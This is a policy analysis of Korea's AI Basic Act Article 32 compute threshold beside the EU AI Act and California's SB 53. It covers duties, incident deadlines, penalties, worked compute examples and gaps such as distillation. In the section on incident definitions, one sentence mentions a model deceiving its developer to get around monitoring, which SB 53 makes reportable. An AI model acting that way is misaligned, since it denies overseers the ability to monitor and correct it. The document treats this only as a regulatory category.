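A weakness of designation is that officials would need to know a model was dangerous before they could act, while a compute threshold can apply before anyone has discovered what the model can do. Designation would therefore work best alongside Article 32, so that officials could use developers' filings to help decide which models to designate.

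The bill was one of nine amendments to the Act that lawmakers proposed between 22 June and 3 August. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would require companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do and to manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems. On 7 August, seven of the nine were before the Assembly's science and communications committee and the other two were open for public comment. The Assembly is not known to have passed the first bill or Kim Hyun's since then.

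The government wants to keep the AI Basic Act at the centre of AI legislation. 조벼리 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, reports that the government's National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework on 6 November for ministries to follow when they write or amend their own laws. The committee's vice-chair said lawmakers had introduced 477 AI-related bills in the current Assembly, at more than four times the monthly rate of the previous one. The framework is meant to make the ministries' laws consistent, but it does not settle whether Article 32 should change.

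### The September debate and the safety budget

As an American debate about slowing AI development reached Korea, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, rejected a slowdown for Korea. In a social media post on 16 September, he argued that a leading country adjusting its speed is very different from a country slowing itself down while it is still catching up. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, reports that Bae called instead for "speed responsibility", meaning that Korea should accelerate research and industrial use while having brakes that work.

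Article 32 is compatible with this position, because it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI or require a licence to release a model. But it is one of Korea's main restraints on frontier AI, and Bae's ministry has suspended most enforcement of it and has not finished the notice. MSIT's roles as promoter and supervisor may also conflict. The ministry is promoting Korean foundation models and plans a national frontier model. If that model exceeded 10^26 FLOP and met the other conditions, MSIT would be supervising a project it had promoted.

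MSIT's proposed 2027 budget of 9.43 trillion won reflects the same priorities. It would give 6.149 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won (0.3% of the budget) to safety and trust, according to figures that Democratic Party lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained from the ministry, reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). Safety and trust spending includes safety evaluations, red-team testing, ethical assessments and work against deepfakes.

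The ratio is 224 to 1, compared with 36 to 1 in 2024. It somewhat overstates the neglect because computing hardware is very expensive. One project to buy servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Safety spending would grow by 36%, from about 20 billion won this year, but spending on performance and infrastructure would grow by 116%, and testing more capable models also takes more staff and computing power. These figures come from the government's proposal, which the Assembly could amend.

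In an interview on 19 November with 김동원 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, Kim Myung-joo, the director of the Korean AI Safety Institute, said that the institute has no guaranteed access to new models before release. This is the problem that concerns him most, and money would not solve it. The institute has evaluated models in the government's foundation model project and taken part in assessments for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly, but other developers do not have to give it access. Kim wants to secure access through diplomacy and new rules.

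He also called for records of the instructions an AI received and the actions it took, so that investigators can find the cause of an accident. He wants a procedure for giving Korea the relevant information when an incident abroad harms Korean users. The draft notice would help with this only if the incident involved a covered model and the company knew about it. The institute plans to open a portal in early 2027 where the public can report harm from AI.

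## The Korean threshold beside those of the EU and California

The EU and California also use training compute to decide which developers have special safety duties, but crossing the threshold has a different legal effect in each place. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", though its developer can contest this. In California, training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP makes a company a "frontier developer", and frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. In Korea, exceeding 10^26 FLOP is one of three conditions for the safety obligations to apply.

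### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest model-level duties only on general-purpose models with systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that come from the capabilities of the strongest models and can spread widely through products built on them. Examples include risks to public health, security and fundamental rights.

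The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

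Designation may be rare for now. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had postponed work on the criteria for designation. An annex to the Act already contains criteria, so the Commission could still designate a model. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, but does not seem to have done so yet.

Developers in this category must evaluate their models. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. Companies that sign it give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time they release it, including why they consider the risks acceptable. They must normally involve independent outside evaluators or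 justify not doing so, whereas the Korean guidelines let a developer rely on its own staff.

Enforcement is also further along in the EU. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest, but enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

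The Commission can also demand access to a model to test it and fine a developer that refuses. The head of Korea's AI Safety Institute has asked for something similar. In serious cases, the AI Office can require a developer to withdraw or recall its model, according to the European Commission.

### California's two tiers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so some duties begin before the model exists.

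Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators.

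A "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines these as risks that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and, usually every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

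Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

Korea and California also differ in how they treat companies that modify another company's model. Under the Korean draft notice, a company whose fine-tuning takes another company's model past the threshold could owe all the duties under Article 32. California's definition of a frontier developer is based on the compute each company itself used, so neither the original developer nor the company fine-tuning the model would seem to qualify unless it had used more than 10^26 FLOP on its own.

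California's threshold may change soon. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions. A federal law could also preempt SB 53, but Congress does not appear to have passed one as of early December 2026. Elsewhere, New York's RAISE Act will start requiring reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours in 2027, and Australia plans to legislate for independent evaluations and incident reports, according to 김동원's overview of 14 November.

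### The three laws side by side

| | EU | California | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | At least 10^26 FLOP |
| **Other conditions** | General-purpose model. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the line | General-purpose model. Revenue above $500 million brings the fuller duties | Most advanced technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights |
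| **Who is bound** | The model's developer | A company that trains, or starts training, the model | The developer, or a company that substantially modifies the AI (guidelines) |
| **Main duties** | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a transparency report, report incidents. Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework | Identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor and respond to incidents, file the results |
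| **What is published** | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed to manage risks (code) | Transparency report. Large developers: framework and summaries of risk assessments | Nothing under Article 32 |
| **What goes only to the state** | Full model report, incident reports | Incident reports. Large developers: summaries of risks from internal use | Results of the safety measures, incident reports |
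| **First incident report** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours (guidelines and draft notice) |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 30 million won (about $20,300), only for defying a corrective order |

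For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty in the European Commission's text of *Article 101* would be $600 million. That is 600 times California's maximum for one violation and almost 30,000 times Korea's.

Korea has the shortest incident deadline. BSA argued that the EU allows longer, citing Article 73 of the EU's Act, which concerns high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets the deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, as the Future of Life Institute's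 *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also records. BSA is therefore right that the EU allows longer, but for a power cut the difference is only one day.

The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the reporting deadline. If hackers steal a model's parameters, the EU code requires a report within five days even if nobody is hurt, but California's definition covers the theft only if it leads to death or injury. California does require a report, even without injury, if a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the Korean draft notice, it is unclear whether either event would count before it harmed someone. However, the Korean definition could cover a violation of one person's rights, which is far less serious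 than anything California requires developers to report.

Unlike the EU and California laws, Korea's is not limited to general-purpose models, and this is the only respect in which its scope is clearly wider. A specialised model for designing viruses, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, could fall under Article 32 but not under the other two laws. No publicly known biology model appears to have come close to that amount of training, so the case is hypothetical for now.

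### Two models under three laws

Consider a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training compute is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and exceeds only the EU threshold. Its developer must notify the Commission and either persuade it that the model is an exception or carry out the duties in Article 55. The training run would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through, but the developer would have to notify the Commission earlier because it would know from its plans that the run would pass the threshold. The developer would have no duties for this model under California's SB 53 or Korea's Article 32, even if tests showed that the model could help someone make a weapon.

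Now take a model that uses one trillion parameters on each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This exceeds all three thresholds. Suppose its developer has $2 billion in revenue and sells a chatbot based on the model everywhere. In the EU, this developer has the same duties as the first. If it has signed the code, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months while the model remains among its most capable, unless little has changed.

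In California, the developer must publish its safety framework and, by the day of release, a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state its summaries on internal use. If its revenue were $400 million, it would only have to publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

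In Korea, whether the developer has obligations under Article 32 depends on the other two conditions. If it accepts that its model meets them, it needs a risk management programme and an incident response system, and it has three months to file the results with MSIT. It could reuse much of its EU compliance work. If it decides that the model poses no "broad and serious" risk, it has no obligations under Article 32 and apparently does not have to tell MSIT of this conclusion, whereas in the EU it would have to make that argument to the regulator.

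### How many models exceed each threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train AI models, had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It could not rule out that another 22 had also reached that level. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI gave no figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

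In January 2026, MSIT believed that no model met the Korean test. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released 11 months earlier, used more than four times the required compute, and it rates this estimate as one of its more precise. MSIT's belief is therefore more likely to reflect a high bar for the risk condition than doubts about compute.

These counts are old, and the numbers have grown since. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. If the central projection is right, the Korean and Californian compute threshold now covers about as many models as the EU's did in mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the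 end of 2028.

Epoch AI's list of 33 models included Chinese, French and Saudi models but no Korean ones. No independent estimate since then appears to put a Korean model above either threshold. Even if a Korean model was just below 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, its successor would need more than ten times as much compute to reach the threshold in Article 32. Unless the planned national frontier model uses that much compute, the companies affected will mostly be foreign.

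### Is compute a good trigger?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers know the figure early. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, in the EU Act's preamble, explains that companies plan and allocate compute before they start training. A regulator can therefore ask for safety work while there is still time to do it. By contrast, no one can test a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained.

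Compute also tracks capability reasonably well. Epoch AI tested this by estimating models' training compute from their benchmark scores alone and comparing the estimates with the known values. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a 10^25 FLOP model from a 10^26 FLOP model in most cases, but not to determine whether a model close to a threshold is above it.

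A high threshold also spares small companies. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost around $100 million, so a start-up is unlikely to fall under Article 32 by accident, though the chance grows as chips get cheaper.

However, developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. In Epoch AI's test, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with 4.6 times its compute. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a company could match the second model above with 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year later, which is below the Korean and Californian thresholds. After four years it would need only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold as well.

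As training runs grow, more models cross a fixed threshold, but equally dangerous models also start to appear below it. To address this, the preamble to the EU's Act, in a passage included in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with measures of capability.

A second gap concerns reasoning at run time. Some models reason at length before they answer, which can make them much more capable. The training that teaches them to do this counts towards the thresholds, but the compute they use while answering does not. Users can therefore get better results by paying for more of this compute, without changing the model's official total.

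Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can also keep a model below the thresholds. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of a stronger model's output would need about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below all three. The EU has done the most to close this gap. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission also counts the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose. The same method would presumably apply to the 10^25 threshold. California's SB 53 counts the compute a developer adds to an existing model, but neither it nor the Korean draft notice clearly covers a new model trained on another's output.

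ITIF would drop compute as a criterion altogether. It argues that compute measures the resources used to build a model, not the effects of using it, and that a small adjustment after training can greatly increase those effects. It also points out that different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's search supports this point, as it found no image generator above 10^25 FLOP, regardless of image quality.

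As an alternative, ITIF wants Korea's AI Safety Institute to test AI after release in high-impact fields, track failures and publish the findings. Korea should probably do this anyway, since it would catch problems that appear only in real use, but it is a poor replacement for Article 32. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it is better to find out before millions of people can use it. The institute would also need to know which of thousands of products to test first, and compute is an easy way to choose them.

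ITIF is right that compute should not be the only test. Compute makes more sense as a first filter that regulators use to choose which models to examine, before basing their decision on evidence about the models themselves.

### How much Korea's extra conditions help

Korea's technology and risk conditions address the objection that a compute threshold covers too many models. These conditions were not yet in the draft decree that ITIF criticised. They do not help with models that the threshold misses, such as a distilled model, an unusually efficient one or one that gains its capability at run time. The EU can designate such a model, but California cannot. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed.

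Korea uses the higher of the two thresholds, but the government could lower it by decree. Copying the EU's designation power would require amending the Act. The lower threshold would be workable in Korea because the other two conditions already protect harmless models, the ones critics usually say a low threshold would burden. With a threshold of 10^25, the Act would cover the first model above if it was advanced and dangerous enough, but not a weather model of the same size.
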